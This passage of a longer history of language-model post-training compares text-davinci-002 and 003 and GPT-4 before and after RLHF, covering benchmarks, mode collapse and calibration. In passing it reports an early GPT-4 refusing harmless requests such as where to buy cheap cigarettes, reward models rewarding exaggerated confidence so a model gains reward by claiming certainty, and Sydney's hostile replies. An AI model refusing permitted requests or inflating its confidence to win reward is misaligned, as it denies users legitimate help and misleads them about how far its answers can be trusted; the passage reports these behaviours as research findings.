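Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Models write the first 60% of the time, and it gets full marks one time in ten. They write the second 40% of the time, and it gets full marks six times in ten. After filtering, the second answer has a probability of 0.24 / (0.06 + 0.24), or 80%. RLHF also reweights answers, by a factor of exp(r(y)/β) in the ideal case, but its reward model scores every answer. FeedME discards answers rated 6 and answers rated 1 alike, so the model doesn't learn how bad a discarded answer was. PPO also has the model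 write new answers throughout training and makes low-scoring ones less likely.

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 (003) on 28 November 2022, some months after text-davinci-002 (002). Comparing them is the nearest thing to a public test of RLHF, because both belong to the GPT-3.5 series and the main difference OpenAI documented is that it used FeedME to train 002 and PPO to train 003. Their training data may also have differed, since OpenAI noted in its index that it generally used the best datasets available when it trained each model. It may also have mixed pretraining text into 003's reinforcement learning, as it had done with InstructGPT.

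This comparison would have another limit even with full records. Because 002 had already learned from human ratings, a small difference between the two models would mean that reinforcement learning adds little to imitating top-rated answers, not that human feedback adds little. RLHF may also have shaped 002 indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI told a researcher that the rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, probably with very few from base models.

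### How 002 and 003 compared on standard tests

Ye and colleagues tested the six models on nine language-understanding tasks, using 21 datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For most datasets, they also used altered inputs from TextFlint, a tool that rewrites test items to check whether a model still gets them right. They tried three prompts per dataset and averaged the results.

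They concluded that 003 was about level with 002 on most tasks and worse at classifying sentiment and at deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning (semantic matching). The table gives some of the models' average scores, in percent.

| Test | 002, no examples | 003, no examples | 002, three examples | 003, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 91.5 | 89.4 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
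| Restaurant reviews, opinion reversed | 68.7 | 54.6 | 72.4 | 70.7 |
| Laptop reviews | 86.4 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Laptop reviews, opinion reversed | 56.7 | 47.0 | 56.7 | 59.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.0 | 91.5 | 87.3 | 85.7 |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 47.4 | 67.2 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| Matching news sentences (MRPC) | 72.7 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 68.5 |
| Matching user questions (QQP) | 63.0 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 83.0 |
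| Questions on a passage (SQuAD 1.1, exact match) | 65.3 | 42.8 | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| Pronoun puzzles (Winograd) | 61.5 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 62.8 |

The paper's summary understates how well text-davinci-003 did without examples in the prompt. In the paper's overview of these zero-shot scores, text-davinci-003 led on 14 of the 21 datasets. It was 20 points ahead on sentence inference and 18 points ahead on matching user questions, one of the tasks the paper said it was worse at.

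Most of this lead disappeared when the prompt included three worked examples. On SNLI, 002 gained 25 points and matched 003. Evidently 002 could already do the task but needed examples to show what the task was. Whatever changed between the two models made this ability easier to use but improved it little.

Some of 003's losses to 002 also disappeared when the model was given examples. The TextFlint software altered restaurant and laptop reviews in three ways each, producing six test sets. In the "opinion reversed" tests, it reverses the reviewer's opinion of one feature and leaves the rest of the review unchanged. A review that praised both the soup and the bread might now criticise the soup, and the model has to judge the reviewer's opinion of the soup. Without examples, 003 scored below 002 on all six sets, by up to 18 points. With three examples, it scored above 002 on five of them.

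The SQuAD result probably reflects how the models phrased their answers. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it has the same words as the reference. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 28% without examples because, according to Ye and colleagues, it wrote whole sentences, many of which contained the right answer. Whole-sentence answers would also explain 003's low score, which rose to 77.9% when it was given examples with short answers.

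Small differences in these results mean little, because Ye and colleagues tested the models on different numbers of items. They used only 100 items per dataset for davinci and code-davinci-002, up to 1,000 for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, and the full set for text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. An accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way with 100 items, and by about 3 points with 1,000. The two review datasets have fewer than 500 items each, so text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were tested on all of them, but their scores on the altered reviews still varied by several points from prompt to prompt.

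The unequal samples matter most for comparisons with the base models. With three examples, davinci scored 96% on laptop reviews and 99% on restaurant reviews, while 003 scored 86% and 93%. Post-training may have reduced the later models' accuracy, an effect known as the alignment tax. The 100 reviews used to test davinci may also have been easier than the rest.

A few differences are too large for sampling error to explain. On SNLI with three examples, davinci scored 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three options. FeedME raised the score to 45% in text-davinci-001. Code-davinci-002 scored 75%, and the three models that followed it scored between 68% and 72%. The big improvement in inference therefore came with the new base model, and neither FeedME nor PPO raised the score further when the prompt contained examples.

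None of this training made the models much more robust. One test used the tool TextFlint to change a number in the text of examples from MNLI, another inference dataset. With three examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo all fell from about 70% accuracy to between 45% and 47% after the change.

### What people preferred

Ye and colleagues used tests with fixed answers, but when OpenAI announced 003, it promised better writing, longer texts and better handling of complex instructions. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* examined some of these improvements. Scale had a commercial interest in the result because it sold OpenAI the human feedback for 003 and used the article to promote Spellbook, its tool for testing models.

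Scale's results agree closely with those of Ye and colleagues on one point. Scale asked both models to sort 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four examples in the prompt, 002 got 91.6% right and 003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be chance. Without examples, 003 did over 30% better than 002, and about as well as 002 did with examples.

Scale's raters also compared the models' explanations of their classifications. In a sample of 100, they preferred 003's explanations about 75% of the time, even though 002 was given an example to follow and 003 was not. But the raters came from the same workforce that had supplied the feedback for 003, so they may have been rewarding the qualities the model had learned to produce.

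Length could be one of those qualities. When Scale had both models summarise the openings of 60 Wikipedia articles, 003's summaries were about 65% longer. When asked for a single sentence, 003 averaged 42 words and 002 averaged 23. The shortest of 003's sentences had 32 words. Scale judged that the extra text was usually useful but wordy, and recommended 002 to customers who wanted brevity. Scale did not check whether raters would still have preferred 003's explanations at equal length.

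Poems are better evidence of a real gain, because making a poem longer does not improve its rhymes. Asked for a short rhyming poem about winter in New York, text-davinci-003 wrote neat couplets, while text-davinci-002 wrote lines that mostly did not rhyme. 003 also came closer to iambic pentameter when asked for it, a request 002 ignored. Multiple-choice tests would miss this kind of progress. But these are single examples chosen by Scale, and they don't show whether the improvement came from PPO or from different data.

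### An early attempt to trace abilities to their sources

On 11 December 2022, less than two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) published an influential account of which training stage produced which ability. A repost appeared as *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023). The account combines test results, reasoning about dataset sizes, and users' impressions, which deserve different amounts of trust.

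Fu and colleagues credited pretraining with the models' fluent text, knowledge of the world and ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. This is hard to dispute, since the GPT-3 of 2020 had only been pretrained and already had all three. They admitted that nobody knew why predicting text teaches a model to learn from examples.

"How does GPT Obtain its Ability?" attributed complex reasoning to training on code, especially reasoning by chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its final answer. The evidence was only correlational, and the article said there was no hard evidence of cause. Davinci, which had seen little code, could not do chain of thought, text-davinci-001 did it badly, and code-davinci-002 did it well. Google's PaLM, whose training data included some code, could also do it. The article proposed a cleaner test, not known to have been run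 at the time, using three models of similar size: code-cushman-001, T5 and Flan-T5.

They thought that code-davinci-002 probably did not start from the original GPT-3, because its training data ran to 2021 instead of 2019 and it could read at least twice as much text at once. If so, code was only one of several things that changed, which is a reason to doubt their conclusion. The jump on SNLI from 35% to 75% likewise suggests that the new base model was responsible, but does not show which of its ingredients mattered.

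They attributed the ability to follow instructions to instruction tuning, by which they meant supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together. They argued that this training "unlocked" abilities the model already had instead of adding new ones, because OpenAI had reported only about 77,000 instruction examples, a tiny amount next to the pretraining data. OpenAI had made the same kind of argument from the amount of computing used, and it has the same weakness. The SNLI scores are better evidence, because 002 did as well when given three examples as 003 did without any.

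Fu and colleagues were least certain about the effects of RLHF. They credited it with longer answers, balanced answers on political subjects, refusals of improper requests, and a tendency to decline questions about things the model did not know. They warned that their comparison of 002, 003 and ChatGPT rested on the collective experience of users. They reasoned that because RLHF was the most prominent difference between the models, most new behaviour must come from it. This doesn't follow, because ChatGPT had also been trained on dialogue, and they thought a separate content filter caused some of the refusals.

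The most surprising claim was that RLHF taught models to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but the essay contains a counterexample. ChatGPT insisted that 3,599 was prime even after acknowledging that it equals 59 × 61. When models declined questions about events after 2021, they may have been following a much simpler habit, such as responding to recent dates.

One of their finer distinctions was better supported. They thought that 002 had lost some of its ability to learn from examples and that 003 had recovered part of it. They suspected that the recovery came from mixing in pretraining text during reinforcement learning, not from the human feedback. Ye and colleagues later tested the models on picking out names and places in text. With three examples, code-davinci-002 scored 67, 002 scored 36 and 003 scored 54. These scores fit the claimed recovery, but its cause is still a guess.

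### The "mode collapse" mistake

In November 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published a post about strange behaviour in text-davinci-002. The model often gave nearly the same answer each time, even at temperatures where davinci gave many different ones. Some of the experiments asked for random numbers, which makes a preference for a few answers easy to see. Conjecture called the behaviour "mode collapse", meaning that a model puts almost all its probability on a few outputs, and the post's title attributed it to RLHF.

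Text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF. Conjecture's post now titled *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) opens with a correction saying that several credible sources had told the author this. OpenAI's model index then confirmed that the model was trained with FeedME. For months, the author had described the mode collapse as "due to RLHF" in discussions with dozens of people, and nobody had objected.

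The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for the models in its paper, which it trained with PPO, and then sold models under the same name that were trained with FeedME. The only public hint was a side note in its January 2022 blog post that described the training method for the models on sale as "similar but slightly different".

The observations still held after the correction, but they were now evidence about a different method. Imitating top-rated answers is apparently enough to make a model repetitive. The formula for filtering suggests why. If raters give full marks mostly to one kind of answer, a model trained on the top-rated answers will mostly give that kind. Some of this narrowing is intended. If a user asks whether something is true and the model puts the chance at 80%, it should say "probably" every time, not "yes" in four runs and "no" in the fifth.

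Once the training methods were public, people could compare 002 with 003, which, unlike 002, had been trained with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported that 003 generally lacked the collapse seen in 002, so some other part of 002's training was probably responsible. This did not rule out RLHF as a cause of collapse. A commenter on the post described a case in which 003 collapsed and 002 did not, and a note added after GPT-4's release acknowledged signs that RLHF had made that model's probabilities more concentrated. Later research found stronger evidence that RLHF reduces variety.

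Measuring the same model after every training stage is a better way to find out which stage caused a change. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* did this for the steps of a typical training pipeline. Users of 002 could not do this because they did not know what its training stages had been.

### How much did RLHF add?

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his 2017 to 2020 work on RLHF at OpenAI. Critics worried about AI safety thought that RLHF had sped up dangerous progress by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied, in part, that RLHF had not mattered much commercially so far, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems.

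Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment. He was wrong about the difference, because ChatGPT also had a new base model, which had brought the largest improvement in inference, as well as earlier fine-tuning and training on dialogue.

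Christiano replied that the difference between 002 and 003 was real but modest. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its training as a conversational assistant, to a release that let anyone try it, and to the public not having noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He believed that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka doubted this, arguing that good examples take a lot of work to produce and are harder to use to stop a model from saying things that embarrass its owner, which had made earlier chatbots fail. Christiano thought those chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

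This disagreement was partly about what to measure. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, to its search engine Bing, and it became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. In the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka argued that if Branwen was right, RLHF determined whether a company could sell such a product. Branwen added that a small gain in average accuracy is weak evidence of how a model behaves when thousands of users are trying to provoke it.

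That is a serious objection to relying on the tests of 002 and 003. Ye and colleagues and Scale both measured performance on ordinary requests, not how often a model produced something terrible. One commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones, which would fit all the evidence.

Sydney was poor evidence for this, though. People outside Microsoft could only guess how it had been trained, and it could search the web, so users could plant text for it to find. Another commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that 002 did not, although 002 had not had RLHF either. This suggested that the cause was poor supervised training by Microsoft rather than the lack of RLHF. Microsoft also confirmed in March 2023 that Sydney ran on GPT-4, so its base model also differed from ChatGPT's.

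Christiano later added a footnote saying he still thought RLHF was great, but that people overestimated its practical effect compared with the training methods companies would otherwise have used.

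## GPT-4, 2023: the base model compared with the trained model

OpenAI compared GPT-4's base model with the finished model on the same multiple-choice exams, on TruthfulQA, and on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Outsiders could not make these comparisons for the GPT-3.5 models. Both GPT-4 versions share the same pretraining, so any difference comes from post-training or from chance.

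OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on contractors' demonstrations, then used PPO to train it against a reward model and a set of automatic graders. It calls the result the "RLHF model". It published no scores for the model after fine-tuning but before PPO, so the results measure post-training as a whole. The InstructGPT paper had reported supervised fine-tuning separately.

### Twenty-eight exams

The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that each version answered correctly, with the largest gains first. AP exams are college-level tests for American high-school students, the AMC exams are school mathematics contests, the USNCO is a chemistry olympiad, and MKSAP is a self-assessment for doctors.

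| Exam | Base model | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3 | 71.7 | +13.4 |
| AMC 12 | 20.0 | 32.0 | +12.0 |
| USNCO (local section) | 51.7 | 63.3 | +11.6 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 | +10.0 |
| AP Physics 2 | 62.2 | 71.1 | +8.9 |
| AP English Literature | 63.6 | 69.1 | +5.5 |
| LSAT | 67.0 | 72.0 | +5.0 |
| AP World History | 94.5 | 98.2 | +3.7 |
| Certified Sommelier | 83.2 | 86.2 | +3.0 |
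| GRE Verbal | 87.5 | 90.0 | +2.5 |
| AP Statistics | 60.0 | 62.5 | +2.5 |
| Advanced Sommelier | 74.8 | 77.1 | +2.3 |
| Introductory Sommelier | 90.5 | 92.2 | +1.7 |
| AP Biology | 98.3 | 96.7 | −1.6 |
| AP US History | 89.1 | 87.3 | −1.8 |
| SAT Reading | 92.3 | 90.4 | −1.9 |
| AP US Government | 85.5 | 83.6 | −1.9 |
| AP Psychology | 98.0 | 96.0 | −2.0 |
| MKSAP | 77.9 | 74.7 | −3.2 |
| AMC 10 | 28.0 | 24.0 | −4.0 |
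| AP English Language | 55.6 | 51.1 | −4.5 |
| AP Environmental Science | 72.5 | 67.5 | −5.0 |
| SAT Math | 91.4 | 86.2 | −5.2 |
| AP Art History | 72.5 | 66.2 | −6.3 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 83.3 | 76.7 | −6.6 |
| SAT Writing | 90.9 | 84.1 | −6.8 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7 | 57.8 | −8.9 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0 | 76.7 | −13.3 |
| **Average** | **73.7** | **74.0** | **+0.3** |

The average barely moved, with 13 scores rising and 15 falling. Many of the individual changes are probably noise. The AMC 12 has only 25 questions, so its 12-point gain amounts to three more correct answers. The model also wrote an explanation, at a temperature of 0.3, before choosing each answer, so a second run could have given different scores. The mathematics results were also mixed, with scores rising on GRE Quantitative and the AMC 12 but falling on SAT Math, AP Calculus and the AMC 10.

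Treating the 28 changes as a random sample gives a 95% range of about −2 to +3 points for the average effect. That rules out a large effect on questions of this kind, but not a small one.

Each prompt included worked examples with explanations and answers, so the base model did not have to guess what the examiners wanted. With these examples, post-training added almost nothing. This result fits the idea that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already has, but it doesn't show how the base model would do if a student typed in a question without examples. OpenAI's risk analysis compared two fine-tuned versions because its outside safety testers could not use the base model effectively.

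The base model, which had received no human feedback, was also well ahead of GPT-3.5 on older benchmarks. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. On HellaSwag the scores were 95.3% and 85.5%, and on DROP they were 80.9 and 64.1. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining.

The before-and-after table does not include GPT-4's most famous result, its score on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. The exam includes written answers, and OpenAI published no score on it for the base model.

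OpenAI said that written answers are hard to compare fairly because the way it asked for them probably favours a model that follows instructions. A base model might respond to an essay question with more essay questions, much as GPT-3 did with the moon landing prompt, and a grader would have to fail it. Post-training may well improve how a model organises an argument or keeps to the point, but multiple-choice scores cannot show whether it does.

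### Where post-training helped: TruthfulQA

On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the post-trained model did much better. OpenAI's system card, a safety document attached to the technical report, puts its accuracy at around 60%, compared with 30% for an earlier version that the card does not identify. In this form of the test, the model chooses from a list of answers, so GPT-4 could not gain marks by hedging. This makes the result more convincing than InstructGPT's automatic scores.

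In one of OpenAI's two examples, GPT-4 was asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and it correctly chose "yes" rather than the answer that repeats the proverb. In the other, it was asked for the surname of an American guitarist called Elvis who was the son of an actor, and it chose Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins.

Post-training probably helped here, but not on the exams, because pretraining favours some of the wrong answers, such as the proverb, and feedback from raters who prefer the true answer makes those wrong answers less likely. The model may already have had the right information before post-training.

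It is less clear how far the result extends to other questions. OpenAI did not check whether its post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions. It had also trained GPT-4 specifically to make fewer false statements. To reduce false claims about the world, it collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, and added human comparisons to the reward model's training data. Ordinary preference data might therefore have achieved less.

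GPT-4 itself, rather than people, produced the comparisons used to train it not to add details to a text it was asked to summarise. It answered a prompt, listed the hallucinations in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version. If it found no more, the original and the rewrite became a training pair. Otherwise it tried again, up to five times. The procedure can only remove errors that GPT-4 detects when it checks its own answers.

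### Gains over GPT-3.5 that mix several causes

OpenAI's other headline figures compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which had also gone through RLHF, so they don't measure what RLHF adds to a base model. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on internal questions designed to provoke factual errors, and 29 points higher at avoiding invented details when working from a given text. Better pretraining, more feedback data and the new training against hallucinations could all have contributed.

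The same problem affects the preference results. OpenAI took 5,214 prompts from users and asked raters which answer the user would have wanted, without telling them which model wrote each one. The raters preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of prompts. They preferred it to the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo on 61.1%, a figure that appears only in the system card.

GPT-4 also complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive subjects such as medical advice 29% more often. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, 0.73% of its responses were toxic, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Post-training probably contributed more to these changes than better pretraining did, since predicting text better would not obviously make a model refuse requests. OpenAI's examples are consistent with this. An early fine-tuned GPT-4 gave an overview of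 how to make a bomb, while the launch version refused.

OpenAI also used a new tool, the rule-based reward model. This is a copy of GPT-4 that takes an answer and a written rubric and classifies the answer as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. During PPO, OpenAI added a reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. It rewarded answering harmless requests because the early version had become overcautious and would not say where to buy cheap cigarettes. The rubrics also let OpenAI override the ordinary reward model where human raters had trained it toward the wrong preference.

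### How post-training damaged calibration

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. On a multiple-choice question, its confidence in an option is the probability it assigns to that letter. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

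ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × | accuracy_m − confidence_m |

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its average confidence is 90%, but only 45 (75%) are right. On the other 40 its confidence is 60%, and 24 (60%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

OpenAI plotted GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU. The base model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007, so its confidence was off by less than a percentage point on average. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high. OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Exam scores had not fallen, so GPT-4 kept its knowledge, but its probabilities became a worse guide to whether its answers were correct.

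The new error may also be larger than 7.4 points in practice, because OpenAI's plots count all four options of each question, including those to which the model gives a low probability. For example, a model might give its top option 95%, split the rest evenly among the other three and be right 80% of the time. It would be off by 15 points on the top option and by 5 points on each of the others, an average of 7.5, but a user who relied on the top option would face the 15-point error.

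Even so, the released GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on at least one kind of question. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested both models on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. GPT-4 started from a much better base model, so it could lose some calibration in post-training and still be better calibrated than GPT-3.5.

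### Why rewarding preferred answers distorts probabilities

Pretraining rewards probabilities that match how often each answer is right. Suppose that for some type of question, option A is right 70% of the time and B is right 30% of the time, and the model cannot distinguish the cases. If it gives A the probability p, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is lowest when p is 0.7, so overconfidence in A increases the loss.

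Reinforcement learning has a different optimum. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, choosing A with probability p earns 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) on average. This average is highest when p is 1, so the best policy is to choose A every time. The KL penalty only partly prevents this. With a β of 0.2, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.4 / 0.2), or about 7.4. This raises the probability of A from 70% to about 95%, although A is still right 70% of the time.

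The trained model's probabilities indicate how likely it is to give an answer, but they are no longer a good estimate of whether that answer is true. Even so, users may well want the model to give the likelier answer every time.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe a related effect, called preference collapse, in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, preference training can push the model's preference for it well above 70%. They argue that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. They found poor calibration in several models, including some trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses human comparisons without a separate reward model.

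Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. Vicuna is a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, without reinforcement learning. The 33-billion-parameter version answered 59% of MMLU questions correctly with an average confidence of 76%, while the original Llama answered 58% correctly with an average confidence of 58%. Part of GPT-4's loss of calibration may therefore have happened before PPO began, but OpenAI gave no figure for the model after supervised fine-tuning alone.

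### Asking for confidence in words

Asking a post-trained model how confident it is may give useful information about its uncertainty even when its token probabilities don't. In 2023 researchers tried this with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on three sets of factual questions. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. So the loss of calibration in OpenAI's plots was partly specific to token probabilities.

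Preference training can also distort a model's stated confidence, though, because that confidence is part of the answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked small open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, before and after preference training. The scores varied fairly widely before the training and were mostly high afterward.

They then looked for the cause in the reward models, using pairs of identical answers. They added a random high confidence score to one answer and a random low score to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the confident version, even when people had rejected the answer. This is good evidence of a mechanism, because nothing else in the pair differed. A language model trained against such a reward model can gain reward by claiming to be sure.

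Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For their Llama model, PPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in 9 of 12 comparisons. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum rose only from about 98.5% to 99.6%, so the ECE would have fallen because accuracy rose. For their other model, Mistral, the ECE rose in most cases, usually only slightly.

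### Attempts to restore calibration

Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other changes the reward during PPO:

new reward = r + 2 (r − average r) (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence now increases the total reward only if r is above the recent average. If that average is 1, an answer with r = 1.5 gets a total reward of 1.9 at a confidence of 0.9, but only 1.1 at a confidence of 0.1. An answer with r = 0.5 gets 0.1 at the higher confidence and 0.9 at the lower.

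On a test of common sense, this second repair cut the Llama model's ECE from 0.17 to 0.05 with no loss of accuracy. But the model hardly got better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Both before and after the repair, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 58% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. A model that is right 77% of the time can get a low ECE by stating 77% confidence in every answer, but that would not help a user decide which answers to check.

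Xiao and colleagues kept preference training unchanged, then fine-tuned the models again on questions with known answers. This brings back the kind of loss used in pretraining, which penalises false certainty. It reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 14–20% to 2–7% across their models. Fine-tuning too heavily for accuracy made calibration harder to maintain, so they added a loss term that pulls the model's confidence towards its measured accuracy in each confidence bin.

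Xiao and colleagues explain the overconfidence of preference-trained models with a threshold, the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model of that kind can reach. A model below the threshold can become calibrated without losing accuracy. By definition, a model above it has to give up some accuracy to become perfectly calibrated, so the theory is useful only if developers can locate the threshold. The preference-trained models they studied were typically below it, which suggests that their overconfidence was avoidable.

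More recent work shows that rewards other than human preferences can also cause overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares different rewards for answers and stated confidence in small Qwen and Gemma models trained on mathematics problems. A reward for correctness alone left a Qwen model overconfident. Rewards based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), made it well calibrated.

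The Brier score discourages exaggeration because a model gets the lowest average penalty by stating its true chance of being right. If it is right 70% of the time, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30. The pattern was similar across the other models and datasets, with one exception that the paper attributes to badly formatted answers. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce calibrated models if the reward depends on calibration. Ordinary preference ratings don't reward calibration, and neither does simply checking whether the answer is right.

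The small versions of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, were still miscalibrated. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) had models label texts for qualities such as politeness and humour. On one dataset, the ECE of the models' stated confidence was 0.329 for GPT-5-mini and 0.270 for GPT-5-nano. OpenAI trained these models in many ways besides RLHF, so these results do not show that human feedback caused the miscalibration.

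Rescaling the confidence scores afterwards with labelled examples cut those errors to 0.031 and 0.008. GPT-5-mini's Brier score improved only from 0.337 to 0.235, slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The rescaled confidence accurately reflected how often the model was wrong, but was still little help in identifying which labels were wrong.

### The errors that OpenAI acknowledged

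OpenAI warned that GPT-4 could be confidently wrong and fail to check its work when it was likely to make a mistake. The system card adds that GPT-4 still tended to hedge, and that this could mislead users, who may come to trust a model because it sounds cautious even though it does not reliably admit its limits. Whether a model should guess or decline to answer later became a separate dispute.

The technical report also states that GPT-4 "can sometimes make simple reasoning errors" that seem inconsistent with its competence in so many fields. GPT-4 did reverse the trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, when the outcome suggests the opposite. But this success is weak evidence that GPT-4 had improved on other reasoning failures, and OpenAI did not say whether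 pretraining or post-training was responsible.

GPT-4 could also be "overly gullible in accepting obviously false statements from a user". InstructGPT had shown the same weakness when answering the question about eating socks. OpenAI published no rates for gullibility or simple reasoning errors, before or after post-training, so other researchers had to measure them.

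## Simple reasoning errors, 2023 to 2026: which disappeared and which persisted

Psychologists and computer scientists started measuring GPT-4's simple reasoning errors within months of its release in 2023. Some of the old errors had almost disappeared by then, but others persisted, and a few kinds still turn up in models released in 2026.

### Trick questions that ChatGPT stopped failing

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, on questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. They used 150 arithmetic problems and 50 questions with a hidden false assumption. The arithmetic problems were new versions of known puzzles, because the models had probably seen the originals in training. The researchers also gave people from an online panel four questions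 each, and kept the answers of the 455 who reported no outside help.

In one arithmetic problem, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the task is to find when the cave was half full. The answer is day 59, because the colony doubled on the last day, though day 30 is a tempting answer. Other problems follow the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. In a third group, the task is to find, for instance, how long five machines need to make five widgets if two machines make two widgets in two minutes. The answer is still two minutes.

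| Model | Arithmetic: correct | Arithmetic: tempting wrong answer | False assumption: noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

People solved 38% of the arithmetic problems and gave the tempting answer to 55%. They missed the false assumption 64% of the time.

Before ChatGPT, bigger models gave the tempting wrong answer more often. The smallest models did so less than 5% of the time, because most of their answers were evasive or made no sense. The rate was 21% for a mid-sized GPT-3 called curie, and between 70% and 90% for the largest GPT-3 models, including text-davinci-003. A model has to follow the question fairly well before it can make this mistake. Curie got 15% of the problems right, but nearly all of these were widget problems, where repeating the most frequent number happens to give the correct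 answer.

One of the false-assumption questions put the Sagrada Família in the wrong city and asked about its architect. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí" without correcting the city, the researchers asked it in a fresh session where the church is. They counted the first answer as an error only if the model then answered Barcelona. On 72% of these questions, text-davinci-003 accepted a false assumption even though it gave the correct fact when asked directly. InstructGPT had made the same kind of mistake when it explained why people should eat socks after meditating.

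### What caused the jump

Hagendorff and colleagues suggested RLHF as a possible cause of the improvement, but said they could only speculate. They thought model size was an unlikely cause, because OpenAI had made ChatGPT-3.5 by fine-tuning text-davinci-003 for chat. That history also counts against RLHF, because OpenAI had already trained text-davinci-003 with PPO, and it still solved only 5% of the arithmetic problems. (The paper dates OpenAI's use of RLHF to text-davinci-002, but OpenAI trained that model with FeedME.) If human feedback was responsible, it must have been the additional feedback used to train ChatGPT. But OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on dialogues, and the training data may have included more puzzles of this kind.

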